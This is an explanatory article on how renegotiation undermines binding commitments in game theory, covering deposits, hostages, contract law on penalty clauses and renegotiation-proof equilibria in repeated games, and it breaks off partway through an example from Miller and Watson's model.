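# Renegotiation and the limits of binding commitment in game theory

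## Why a commitment that both sides want to change is hard to keep

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can rely on when they act. Deposits, contract penalties and threats of retaliation mostly work by attaching a bad outcome to misbehaviour. If they succeed, nobody misbehaves and the bad outcome never happens. Renegotiation means replacing an agreed plan or contract with another that all parties accept. It undermines commitments because the bad outcome is often bad for everyone, including the side it was meant to protect, so once somebody has misbehaved, all the parties would rather avoid it. Economists began studying the problem in earnest in the late 1980s, in work on long-term contracts and repeated games.

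### A deposit that nobody wants to burn

Suppose a supplier has promised to finish a job by a deadline. Finishing on time requires overtime that costs the supplier 70, and the customer gains 90 if the job is on time. To make the promise believable, the supplier pays a deposit of 100 into an account. If the job is on time, the supplier gets the deposit back. If it is late, the account destroys the money a week later. Being late would therefore cost the supplier 100, while being on time costs 70, so the supplier works the overtime.

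Suppose instead that the account releases the money if both parties sign a form before the week is out. If the job is late, the customer has already missed out on the 90, but the parties can still keep the 100 from being destroyed. Both want to, so they sign and take 50 each. A supplier who expects this will be late, because lateness now costs only 50, which is less than the overtime. The customer ends up with 50 instead of 90, the supplier saves 20, and the pair is 20 worse off than if no release form existed. A customer who foresees this will not pay extra for a punctual job.

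This result depends partly on the even split. If the supplier were a poor bargainer and recovered less than 30 of the 100, being late would still cost more than 70 and the threat would work. With an even split, a deposit above 140 would also be enough. Renegotiation therefore weakens a penalty but need not eliminate it. But suppliers have limited cash to lock away, and a supplier with all the bargaining power would recover the whole deposit, whatever its size.

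There are three basic ways to repair the deposit, and versions of them turn up in nearly every setting where renegotiation causes trouble.

The obvious remedy is to pay the deposit to the customer instead of destroying it. The default outcome, which is what the existing contract prescribes if renegotiation fails, sets each party's bargaining position. When the default is to destroy the deposit, both sides gain from a deal. When the default is to pay the customer 100, anything the supplier recovers is an equal loss to the customer, so they have no reason to make a deal, and lateness again costs the supplier the full 100. But the customer now gets 100 from a late job and only 90 from a punctual one, and may cause a delay, for example by keeping the supplier off the building site. *A theory of efficient penalty* summarises the argument of Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who defended the courts'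 refusal to enforce penalty clauses on the ground that the payee has a reason to induce the breach. Garvey (1994), in *Money transfers versus hostages as guarantors of contractual performance*, adds that the holder of a bond may claim a breach that never happened, unless a court can work out who caused it.

With the numbers above, a smaller deposit fixes this. At 80, the supplier still prefers to work overtime and the customer still prefers to have the job done on time. American law also limits the deposit. Edlin and Schwartz explain in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts* that agreed damages may not exceed a reasonable advance estimate of what the other side stood to gain, which here is 90. But the fix works only if somebody knows that figure. If the customer's own project has slipped and punctuality is now worth only 20, the customer would rather have a delay and a payment of 80.

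Another suggestion is to use a hostage, meaning an object worth less to the holder than to the party who hands it over. The customer then no longer wants a delay, but both sides can again gain from a deal after one. Suppose the supplier deposits a machine worth 100 to the supplier and 30 to the customer. After a delay, returning the machine creates a gain of 70. If they split that evenly, the supplier buys the machine back for 65, which is less than the 70 the supplier gains by being late, so the job is late. A machine worth 50 to the customer would cost 75 to buy back, which is enough to deter the delay. Garvey concludes that a hostage has no advantage over a money bond unless courts or the holder's reputation back it up.

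Another way to keep the commitment is to involve an outsider. If a late supplier forfeits the 100 to a charity, and the release form also needs the charity's signature, the supplier and customer cannot save anything by agreeing between themselves. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, consider a related scheme, in which two parties promise a large sum to a designated outsider if they ever renegotiate. Suppose the account still destroys a late supplier's deposit, but rescuing the money triggers a payment of 150 to the outsider. Rescue is then worthwhile only if the outsider waives the payment, and the outsider has every reason to do so in return for a share of the 100, because it gets nothing if the money is destroyed. If all three share the 100 evenly, lateness costs the supplier 67, which is just low enough that the job is late again.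 Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that the scheme needs an "incorruptible" outsider, and they speculate about a market for third parties known for their integrity. The charity arrangement is sturdier because the 100 is transferred rather than destroyed, so the three have no loss to avoid by renegotiating, although the charity now gains if the job is late.

Finally, renegotiation may itself be expensive. If the release form requires lawyers who charge 50, only 50 is left to divide, so the supplier recovers 25 and lateness costs it 75. Any fee above 40 is enough to get the job done on time. In *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, a study of firms that compete repeatedly on price, Andersson and Wengström find that even small renegotiation costs can matter. In Muramoto (2013), *Strategic Determination of Renegotiation Costs*, one party can take an action that changes these costs.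 For example, a supplier who intends to be late might arrange in advance for a cheaper lawyer.

### Breach, replacement and renegotiation

People say that a promise "fell through" in at least three quite different situations.

In a breach, one party breaks the agreement and the others object. A government that stops paying its bondholders is in breach, and so is a firm that undercuts its partners in a price-fixing ring. The usual remedy is a court or, where there is none, retaliation.

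Limited commitment means that one side can replace or abandon its own announced plan without the other's consent. A shop that sells a coat at full price in November can halve the price in January without breaking any agreement. But customers who expect the lower price will wait, so the shop would be better off if it could commit to keeping the price up. An employer who raises next year's target after seeing how much a worker can do has the same problem.

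Renegotiation requires the consent of every party, and Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, call it "collective opportunism". They stress that the contractor (the party that works under the contract) keeps every right the old terms gave until both sides accept new ones. A party can therefore always refuse to renegotiate and fall back on the default outcome, whereas limited commitment leaves it no such fallback. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, compare three regimes for a buyer dealing with a supplier over two periods: a long-term contract that nobody can revise, a long-term contract that can be revised by consent, and a series of short-term contracts.

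Limited commitment includes sellers who cut their prices and principals who exploit what they have learned under short-term contracts. Renegotiation includes forgiveness after a betrayal in a repeated game, changes to long-term contracts, and waived penalties in mechanisms (rules that turn the parties' messages into an outcome). It also includes hold-up, where one party bargains over the terms after a partner has sunk an investment and takes the return on it, though the investor consents rather grudgingly. Sovereign debt and treaties involve both breach, in the default, and renegotiation, in the restructuring that follows. AI agents can involve limited commitment, when an operator changes its plan alone by quietly rewriting its own software, or renegotiation, when two programs agree on new terms.

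The parties to a contract can agree to change it without the consent of everyone it affects. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a firm that promises its workers high severance pay to deter a potential competitor, which can see that the promise will make the firm reluctant to shrink. Once the competitor has irreversibly entered the market, the firm and its workers both want to drop the severance terms, and the competitor welcomes this too. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, study how much a contract with a third party can still influence a rival when its signatories are free to revise it.

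### What subgame perfection tests

Game theorists' standard test of whether a threat is believable is whether it can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating after any history of play. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman recounts a threat from twelfth-century England that fails this test. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage to guarantee a promise, then broke the promise and used the time to prepare for a siege. Stephen threatened to kill the boy but could not bring himself to do it. Because he preferred, on his own, not to carry out the threat, no subgame-perfect equilibrium could include it.

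The continuation is what the players' strategies prescribe from a given history onward. In the original deposit contract, the continuation after a late finish is that the money burns. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for every party, as burning the 100 is dominated by taking 50 each. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one period later relative to one now. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 next year counts as 90 today. A threat of future losses is weaker when δ is lower. Losing 10 in every period from the next one onward is equivalent to losing 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 90 when δ = 0.9 and 40 when δ = 0.8. A supplier who can save 70 by being late would therefore be deterred when δ = 0.9 but not when δ = 0.8.

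If the job is late, each party decides separately whether to sign the release form, with an even split if both do. If each expects the other not to sign, neither gains by signing alone. "Neither signs" is therefore an equilibrium, even though it gives each party 0 when 50 each is available. The supplier therefore expects to lose 100 by being late, and so finishes on time. The whole plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it depends on both parties letting the 100 go to waste if the job is late, because each expects the other not to sign.

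"Both sign" is also an equilibrium of the signing stage, and it leads to a late job. Subgame perfection can't select between the two equilibria because it considers only deviations by a single player, not joint ones. Breach is a deviation by a single player, so subgame perfection covers it. It covers limited commitment only if the modeller has included "announce a new plan" among that player's moves, so that the player can replace a plan alone.

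*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that the standard theory of cooperation is inconsistent, because it assumes that players can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start but cannot renegotiate after a betrayal. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A threat to cheat forever after any betrayal can sustain cooperation, and it is subgame-perfect because neither player wants to cooperate while the other cheats. But if the players can talk, the victim might well propose to overlook the betrayal and carry on, and the cheat would happily agree. Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter notion, the renegotiation-proof equilibrium, which relies only on threats that the players would not agree to drop.

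### Should people be able to ban revision?

If renegotiation does this much damage, the parties might want to forbid it. Dewatripont and Maskin base their argument on a complete contract, which provides for everything the parties will be able to observe and prove. Future renegotiation can never help these parties, because any improvement could have gone into the contract at the start, but it can easily hurt them. Their classic example is a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is over and everyone would be happy to cancel the test, because nobody wants to sit or mark it, so pupils who expect the cancellation do not study.

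In that example, an irreversible decision changes what people want. New information can too. Parties who accepted some inefficiency in exchange for insurance will want to undo it once they know how things turned out. In both cases the revision is an improvement when they make it, but the damage happens earlier, when people act expecting the revision.

Courts tend not to enforce clauses that rule out later changes. Justice Cardozo gave the reason in a 1919 New York case: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." If two people can agree to drop a penalty, they can also agree to drop their promise to keep it. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that the law should do more to help parties who want to bind themselves, since sticking to a contract that both later want to modify may leave them better off. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable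 Contracts*, treats whether to enforce such clauses as one of the hardest questions in contract law, because the answer depends on whether freedom of contract includes the freedom to limit one's later freedom to contract.

The best-known argument against a ban on renegotiation is that contracts are never complete. Suppose a flood raises the cost of finishing on time to 130. The supplier will be late whatever happens, and destroying the deposit is pure waste. A complete contract would have excused floods, but the parties forgot to include that exception, so they can avoid the waste only by revising the contract. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, argues that parties who know their contract has gaps have no reason to put a ban in it, so the gaps cannot explain why courts should ignore a ban that the parties chose deliberately. This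 is reasonable, but it assumes that people know where the gaps are.

Schmitz objects to bans on revision for a different reason, which applies even to complete contracts. A principal hires a contractor with no money for a job in two stages. The principal cannot see the contractor's effort and can only pay bonuses for success. To illustrate his formulas with numbers, suppose a success is worth 5 to the principal, and effort costs the contractor 1 and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. A bonus of 2.5 is then just enough to induce effort in a single stage. If courts enforce a ban on revision, the principal does best by offering the second-stage bonus only if the first stage succeeded. The prospect of losing that bonus motivates the contractor in the first stage, so the principal can pay a smaller bonus for first-stage success. After a first-stage failure, though, both would like to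 restore the second-stage bonus, because the principal's expected profit from that stage would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the contractor would gain 0.5.

If courts ignore the ban, the principal knows this will happen and offers bonuses in both stages from the start. Her expected profit falls from 3.1 to 3.0, while the contractor's expected gain rises from 0.5 to 1.0. So here the ban would make the pair poorer in total, but the principal would still want it because it shifts money towards her. This result depends on the contractor's lack of money. A contractor who could pay up front would buy the better arrangement, and the case against the ban would disappear.

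Renegotiation can also do good without weakening anyone's incentives. Edlin and Schwartz consider a supplier who would owe the customer an enormous penalty for not performing. The supplier never pays the penalty, because it either performs or pays the customer a smaller sum to be released. If finishing on time would cost the supplier 95 but is worth only 90 to the customer, the supplier can pay between 90 and 95 for permission to be late, and both gain. An enforced ban on renegotiation would make the supplier spend 95 to provide a benefit worth 90. A ban with exceptions for cases like this one, or for floods, would be better, but a court would then have to distinguish a genuine change in costs from a supplier's unwillingness to work overtime.

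## Equilibria that survive renegotiation in repeated games

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish misbehaviour by treating each other worse later, without a deposit or a court. But they can also agree to drop that punishment. Farrell and Maskin study this problem in the following prisoner's dilemma, repeated forever. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

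| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round both players would defect and get 0.

### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

Suppose the players plan to cooperate until somebody defects, and to defect forever after that. A player who defects gains 1 at once, by getting 3 instead of 2, and then loses 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The threat therefore deters defection if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/3.

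A threat to punish defection with payoffs of 0 forever is not credible if the players can renegotiate, because after a defection both would rather forgive and get 2 each.

In 1983 Farrell conjectured that permanent defection was the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that could survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, disproved this by finding punishments that benefit the victim. In the simplest version, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. The offender gets −1 in the punishment round and the victim gets 3. The offender would prefer to skip the punishment, but the victim refuses because returning to cooperation immediately would give the victim only 2 in that round.

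The penance also has to deter defection. A player who defects gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round, a loss worth 3δ today, so δ must again be at least 1/3. An offender might also refuse to do the penance. Defecting while the victim defects gives 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1, but the penance then starts again and the next round brings −1 instead of 2. This loss is also worth 3δ, so the offender does the penance if δ is at least 1/3. The victim already gets 3, the highest payoff in the table, and has no reason to deviate.

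Both plans therefore need δ to be at least 1/3, so the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder for these players to sustain. The thresholds match because, at δ = 1/3, the penance of one round at −1 followed by 2 in every later round is worth exactly 0 to the offender, the same as permanent defection. Unlike permanent defection, the penance doesn't hurt the victim.

This is the same repair as paying a deposit to the customer instead of burning it. The deposit could make the customer hope for a late job, but here nobody wants to provoke a defection, because the victim loses 3 in that round (−1 instead of 2) and gains only 1 from the penance a round later.

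### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations Pareto-dominates another. The plan with permanent defection fails because both players prefer the continuation in which they cooperate to the one in which they defect. The plan with penance passes because the offender prefers cooperation to the penance, while the victim prefers the penance.

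Their Theorem 1 identifies the payoffs that patient players can sustain in this way. It relies on a quantity that they call the cheating payoff: the most that a player can get in one round by responding as well as possible to what the other player is doing. Suppose the players want average payoffs of v₁ and v₂ per round. These must be feasible, and each must exceed what the player could secure against a rival bent on doing harm, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem then requires a pair of actions for punishing player 1 that meets two conditions:

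- player 1's cheating payoff is less than v₁
- player 2's payoff is at least v₂

It also requires a pair of actions for punishing player 2, with the roles swapped. If both pairs exist, v₁ and v₂ are WRP payoffs for every δ close enough to 1. Conversely, if v₁ and v₂ are WRP payoffs, such pairs exist, except that the cheating payoff may equal the agreed payoff instead of falling below it.

The condition on player 1 uses the payoff from cheating during the punishment, rather than the payoff from accepting it, because player 1 has to go along with the punishment. In the penance round the offender gets −1 but could get 0 by defecting, so the payoff that must be below 2 is 0. The condition on player 2 ensures that the punisher earns at least as much during the punishment as in normal times, and so gains nothing by calling it off. In the prisoner's dilemma the penance holds the offender's cheating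 payoff to 0 and gives the punisher 3. Patient players can therefore sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than 0, just as they could without renegotiation.

Farrell and Maskin prove that the conditions are sufficient by having the players use the punishing actions for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal play. If the offender resists, the punishment starts again. If the punisher fails to punish, the players start punishing the punisher. The punishment must be long enough that the offender's prospects at its start deter the original offence, but short enough that those prospects are still better than the cheating payoff, because otherwise the offender would rather resist forever. When δ is close to 1, some length satisfies both requirements. As the punishment proceeds, the offender's prospects improve and the punisher's get worse or stay the same, so at no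 point would both players like to skip ahead.

The proof of the converse uses the continuation that is worst for player 1. Player 2 must get at least v₂ there, because otherwise both players would prefer the original plan. Player 2 also can't make a sacrifice in the first round of this continuation. If it did, the later rounds would be better for player 2 and, since they can't be better for both players, at least as bad for player 1. They would then be a stronger candidate for the worst continuation, which is a contradiction. Player 1 must also be unable to get more than v₁ by resisting in that first round, because otherwise player 1 would resist.

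Thirty years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a gap in the published proof, described in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, that concerns normal play rather than punishment. Günther's 2017 working paper of the same title gives a game in which the four possible outcomes pay (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 0). The players can average (2.5, 1) by using the outcome (2, 2) half the time and (4, 0) three-eighths of the time, but they can't achieve this in a single round by randomising independently, so they have to vary their actions from round to round. Their prospects then vary too, and the continuation at one date might dominate the continuation at another. Farrell and Maskin thought a particular construction could always prevent this, but it can fail in Günther's game. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) explain in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that the corrected theorem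 has a slightly stronger requirement, which is that at least one of the two punishers must do strictly better while punishing than in normal play. The prisoner's dilemma easily meets this requirement, and the examples below don't depend on such borderline cases.

### Where renegotiation hurts

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the punisher can hold the offender to the lowest possible payoff and still earn the highest payoff in the game. In most games, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

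In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce. If production is free and the price is 2 minus total output, the firms can earn at most 1 between them, by producing one unit in total. If they could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any division of that profit, even one that gave a firm 1% of it, because each could threaten to produce two units and drive the price to zero, although it would then earn nothing itself.

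If the firms can renegotiate, the best punishment for firm 1 has it produce nothing while firm 2 produces some quantity q and earns q(2 − q). Firm 1 could cheat by producing (2 − q)/2, which would earn it (2 − q)²/4. The smaller firm 1's agreed share, the more firm 2 must produce to hold the cheating payoff below that share, and beyond one unit, extra output reduces firm 2's own profit. If firm 1's share is 1/9, firm 2 has to produce 4/3 and earns 8/9, the same as under the agreement. If firm 1's share is any smaller, firm 2 would rather forgive than punish. An equal split therefore survives renegotiation, but a split that gives either firm 1/9 of the collusive profit or less does not.

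The limits are tighter in a Bertrand duopoly, where the firms set prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. Suppose firm 2 punishes firm 1 by taking the whole market at some fixed price. Firm 1 can undercut that price slightly and earn almost the same profit, so its cheating payoff is at least as high as firm 2's profit. By Theorem 1, firm 1's agreed share must then be larger than firm 2's. The same argument with the firms swapped shows that firm 2's share must be larger than firm 1's. These requirements contradict each other, so with fixed prices the firms can sustain only zero profits.

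Firm 2 can do better by choosing its price at random, so that firm 1 doesn't know what to undercut. It can pick the probabilities so that firm 1 expects at most some amount π, whatever price firm 1 sets. Firm 2 then expects π(1 − ln π), which is more than π. This can sustain a division of the full collusive profit if each firm's share is above about 0.318. At that share, firm 2 can hold firm 1 to 0.318 and earn the remaining 0.682.

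There are two reasons to be careful with this number. The theorem assumes that players can check afterwards what probabilities the other used. Farrell and Maskin think they could do without this assumption, while Kivinen and Kuzmics, who also make it, call it "extremely strong". The result also depends on firms being able to undercut by arbitrarily small amounts. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) finds that if firms can choose only from a discrete set of prices, the WRP requirement eliminates no relevant equilibrium outcome. Theorem 1 shows why for an equal split. Suppose prices are in whole cents, and firm 2 punishes by charging the lowest price at which it still earns half the monopoly profit. To undercut, firm 1 must charge at least a cent less, which earns it less than half the monopoly profit, so the punishment works without randomness.

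In a variant of stone-scissors-paper due to Shapley, renegotiation destroys cooperation altogether. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to randomise evenly, which gives each an average of 1/3. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win.

Suppose player 2 tries to punish player 1. Whatever mixture of the three options player 2 uses, player 1 can play the option that beats the likeliest one. Player 1 then wins at least as often as player 2 could win with that mixture against any play. Player 1's payoff from cheating is therefore at least as high as player 2's payoff from punishing, so, as with fixed prices in the Bertrand case, neither player's agreed payoff can exceed the other's. This applies to every continuation. If two continuations each give the players equal payoffs,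 one Pareto-dominates the other unless their payoffs are the same. Every continuation must then be worth the same, so there are no punishments and the players can get only 1/3 each.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that tiny changes to this game's payoffs restore an efficient WRP equilibrium, and that sufficiently patient players have one in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions. Their argument moves along the efficient payoffs from player 2's favourite to player 1's. At player 2's favourite, player 2 has a lot to lose and is easy to punish, while player 1 is hard to punish. The reverse is true at player 1's favourite, and somewhere in between both can be punished. So renegotiation rarely rules out efficiency, but it does restrict how the players can divide the gains, as it did for the two firms.

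Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar restriction when one person depends on another's information. For example, a minister might repeatedly take advice from an official with somewhat different aims, and learn after each decision whether the official told the truth. The minister would most like to hear the truth and then follow only the minister's own aims. Without renegotiation, the minister can get this by threatening to ignore the official forever after a lie. But ignoring the official hurts both of them, so the minister may not want to carry out the threat.

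No other punishment can replace it. The minister must do at least as well while punishing as in normal times, which already give the minister the best possible result. The minister can match that result only by continuing to believe honest reports, and then the official can gain by lying again. The minister therefore has to accept a lower payoff, for example by choosing compromise policies in return for the truth. In a standard version of the model, the minister's best WRP payoff falls as the official's bias grows. Without renegotiation, the bias would not affect the best payoff a patient minister could get.

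### Comparing one equilibrium with another

Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) is a rather lenient test. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection fails the test when it is used as a threat to support cooperation. It passes as a plan on its own because that plan has only one continuation, so there is no other to dominate it. But players who can talk would be unlikely to accept 0 forever when the plan with penance would give them 2 each.

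Farrell and Maskin therefore call a WRP equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if no other WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates any of its continuations. Under SRP, patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain only efficient payoffs, including 2 each. In the Cournot duopoly, the minimum share rises from 1/9 to 1/4. The punishments that supported smaller shares had firm 2 produce more than one unit. This wastes profit, and another WRP equilibrium would make both firms better off. If firm 2 produces exactly one unit, no profit is wasted, but firm 1 can get 1/4 by cheating.

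A wasteful punishment can survive renegotiation if the punisher does well enough during it. Farrell and Maskin illustrate this with two firms that can each advertise "high", "low" or "dirty". If one firm advertises high and the other low, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If both advertise high, each gets 1. If one advertises high and the other dirty, the high advertiser gets −2 and the dirty one gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. It is efficient for one firm to advertise high and the other low, and the firms can divide the total of 3 by taking turns. To punish a firm, the other advertises dirty while the offender advertises high. The punisher gets 2, and the offender can get no more than 0 by switching to low or dirty. This punishment supports any division in which each firm gets between 1 and 2.

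These divisions are also SRP. The punishment gives the punisher 2, and no WRP equilibrium gives the punisher more, so the punisher would not gain by switching to another one. Farrell and Maskin's sufficient condition for SRP equilibria generalizes this argument. It starts from the efficient WRP division that is worst for player 1. Some punishment of player 1 must give player 2 at least as much as that division does, while holding player 1's cheating payoff strictly below player 1's share of it. The same must hold with the players swapped, and each player's worst division must be strictly worse for that player than the other's worst division. If these conditions hold, every efficient WRP payoff is SRP for δ close enough to 1.

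The Bertrand duopoly narrowly fails this condition. No efficient WRP division gives firm 2 more than about 0.682, and if firm 2 earns that much while punishing, it can hold firm 1's cheating payoff to 0.318 but no lower. Because random prices waste some of the profit, there is always a point in the punishment at which another WRP equilibrium would make both firms better off. That equilibrium also relies on wasteful punishments and has the same weakness. Farrell and Maskin report that no SRP equilibrium exists for δ close to 1, which is an uncomfortable result because the firms must still choose prices.

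### Rival definitions

Many of the competing definitions differ in which alternatives players may consider when deciding whether to abandon a continuation. Under WRP, they consider only other continuations of the same equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989) arrived at this definition independently and called it internal consistency. They also wanted to allow comparisons between equilibria while avoiding SRP's problem of non-existence.

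Their solution is to test the alternative in the same way. Suppose players carrying out a punishment under plan P notice that plan Q would be better for both. If Q at some point involves a continuation that P would improve on, the players can doubt that Q would last, and so stay with P. Bernheim and Ray call a set of equilibria consistent if it dominates, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, every set that dominates it. Consistent sets always exist, but they can be odd. In the prisoner's dilemma, for some intermediate values of δ, the only consistent behaviour is cyclical. Farrell and Maskin doubt that the players would find the reasoning convincing when Q is itself consistent, because the same argument would then support staying with Q.

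Pearce (1987) dropped internal consistency. In a milder plan for the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect for one round after an offence and then cooperate again. This deters defection if δ is at least 1/2, but it isn't WRP, because both players would rather skip the bad round. Pearce argues that this isn't a good enough reason to skip it, because players who need threats to cooperate will need them again next time. They should abandon a punishment only if some other self-sustaining plan never leaves them that badly off. On this view, the losses that renegotiation causes disappear as δ approaches 1. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) developed the approach for symmetric games.

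Asheim (1991) assumed that the original plan remains available as a social norm, to which any player can insist on returning at any time. This can make it dangerous to accept an offer to renegotiate. Suppose player 1 has defected, and both players are supposed to defect for one round. Player 2 proposes that they skip it and cooperate. If player 1 agrees and cooperates, player 2 can defect, get 3, leave player 1 with −1 instead of 0, and then insist on the norm. The norm prescribed defection for player 2 in that round, so player 2 escapes punishment. Player 1 therefore has good reason to turn the offer down, and the punishment goes ahead although both would prefer to skip it. This depends on the old agreement keeping its authority after the players have agreed to set it aside, whereas Farrell and Maskin assume that it loses that authority.

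If the game has a known last round, the players can reason backwards from it. Benoit and Krishna (1993) take the equilibria of the last round and discard the dominated ones. For the round before, they allow only promises and threats that rely on the remaining equilibria, discard the dominated plans again, and repeat this back to the first round. Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a two-round example. The players would like to get 4 each in the first round, but either could get 5 by deviating. The last round has two equilibria, one worth 3 each and one worth 1 each. If the players could not renegotiate, they could threaten to play the worse equilibrium after a deviation, and would get 4 and then 3. But they would never agree to play the worse equilibrium once they could renegotiate, so the threat is not credible and they get 3 in both rounds.

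Reasoning backward from the last round gives clear but sometimes strange answers. Ray describes a lender who can punish a default only by making the borrower use a worse project for later loans. The lender gets the same interest either way, so it has no reason to relent. To put illustrative numbers into Ray's formulas, suppose the last loan can be at most 100, because the borrower would default on anything larger. The threat of the worse project supports a loan of 120 in the round before that, then 144, then 172.8. But suppose the worse project can absorb only 150. Imposing it on a loan of 172.8 would cost the lender interest, so the lender would rather forgive the default. Without that threat, the loan one round earlier falls back to 100, and the build-up starts again. Over eight rounds, the loans from first to last are 172.8, 144, 120, 100, 172.8, 144, 120 and 100. Benoit and Krishna find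 that as the number of rounds grows, the payoffs that survive renegotiation either shrink to a single point or, more usually, become efficient.

No definition has gained general acceptance, mainly because the infinite game has no last round to start from. A plan is credible if the players would not abandon it for another credible plan, which makes the definition circular. SRP avoids this circularity by counting every WRP equilibrium as a possible alternative. Farrell and Maskin admit that this is probably too strict, because some of those alternatives would not survive renegotiation themselves. Even WRP may not settle what is internally consistent. Ray points out that if players can choose tomorrow between two equilibria, each favouring one of them, they can use that choice as a threat, which may support an outcome today that is better for both than either equilibrium.

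The definitions also rest on different assumptions about whether people still take a broken agreement seriously and whether someone who proposes to forgive can expect to be trusted. Mathematics alone can't settle which assumptions are right. Some papers instead include the conversation in the game. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, for example, proposing to drop a punishment is itself a deviation. Having more than two players complicates the problem further, because some of them may renegotiate without the rest.

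Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that WRP is at least a necessary condition for surviving renegotiation, so it is most useful for negative results. If no WRP equilibrium gives the minister the best possible payoff, no equilibrium that meets a stricter definition does either. A claim that some outcome would survive renegotiation is harder to defend, because it depends on which alternatives the players would take seriously. This hardly matters for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the one-round penance is both WRP and SRP when the players are patient.

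## Whether players who can talk after a betrayal still punish it

Most of the definitions in the previous section assume that players will drop a punishment if both would gain from dropping it. They don't model the conversation in which one player makes an offer, the other answers it, and a refusal may affect how the two treat each other afterwards. Two theories include this conversation in the game, and they differ on what renegotiation can undo.

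### Offers that backfire

In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov and Strulovici add a short stage to the end of every round. At most one player, chosen at random, may propose a plan for the rest of the game, which the other player accepts or refuses. If the plan is an equilibrium and the other player accepts it, both players must follow it. Without that rule, the players could treat every proposal as meaningless, and renegotiation would change nothing.

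In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation pays 2 each. Suppose the players are in the middle of a punishment and each expects an average of only 0.5 per round. Player 1 could propose that they cooperate from now on and get 2 each. But both players understand that player 2 will refuse, and that after a refusal player 1 will always cooperate while player 2 defects in 60% of the rounds. Player 2 would then average 2.6 and player 1 would average 0.2, so player 2 prefers to refuse, and player 1 prefers to stay silent and get 0.5. A more generous offer would not help, because any plan that gives player 1 more than 0.5 gives player 2 less than 2.5, which is below the 2.6 player 2 gets by refusing.

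Safronov and Strulovici compare this to bribery. A bribe may benefit both parties, but people don't offer one if they expect the other party to report them for a reward.

With this kind of deterrence, patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain any feasible payoffs above 0 each, including wasteful ones. Both players may prefer another continuation and still be unable to get to it. So not everyone agrees that a plan must at least satisfy weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP), which rules out plans with one continuation that both players prefer to another.

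The deterrence fails when no outcome is good enough to reward a player for refusing a proposal. Suppose two partners choose between two projects. They get 3 and 2 if both choose the first, 2 and 3 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. By choosing at random, either partner can hold the other to an average of 1.2, so without renegotiation, patient partners could end up with little more than that. With frequent chances to make proposals, each can count on at least 2. Partner 1 can always propose that they choose the second project forever, and partner 2 has no reason to refuse because that gives partner 2 the highest payoff in the game. If only partner 1 can make proposals, partner 2 loses this protection and may again get as little as 1.2. If the same outcome is best for both players, it is the only one still possible after renegotiation.

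The theory's weak point is the shared understanding it requires. Player 2 has to regard an offer of peace as an offence, and player 1 has to accept being punished for making it. Safronov and Strulovici show that this understanding would be stable once people had it, but not that people would arrive at it.

### What happens when bargaining fails

In Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, players bargain at the start of every period, before they act, and can pay each other money. If they agree, they choose the plan with the highest joint payoff and divide the gain in fixed proportions that represent their bargaining power. If they don't agree, no money changes hands that period, and their actions depend on the history of the relationship and may be wasteful.

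A betrayal can therefore worsen the offender's bargaining position without leading to a wasteful outcome. Suppose that in each period a contractor can do a job that costs him 4 and is worth 10 to the principal, and no court will enforce either payment or performance. The two have equal bargaining power, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. While they are on good terms, the contractor does no work unless they agree. If they agree, they gain 6 in total, so the principal pays 7 in advance, the contractor does the job, and each ends up with 3.

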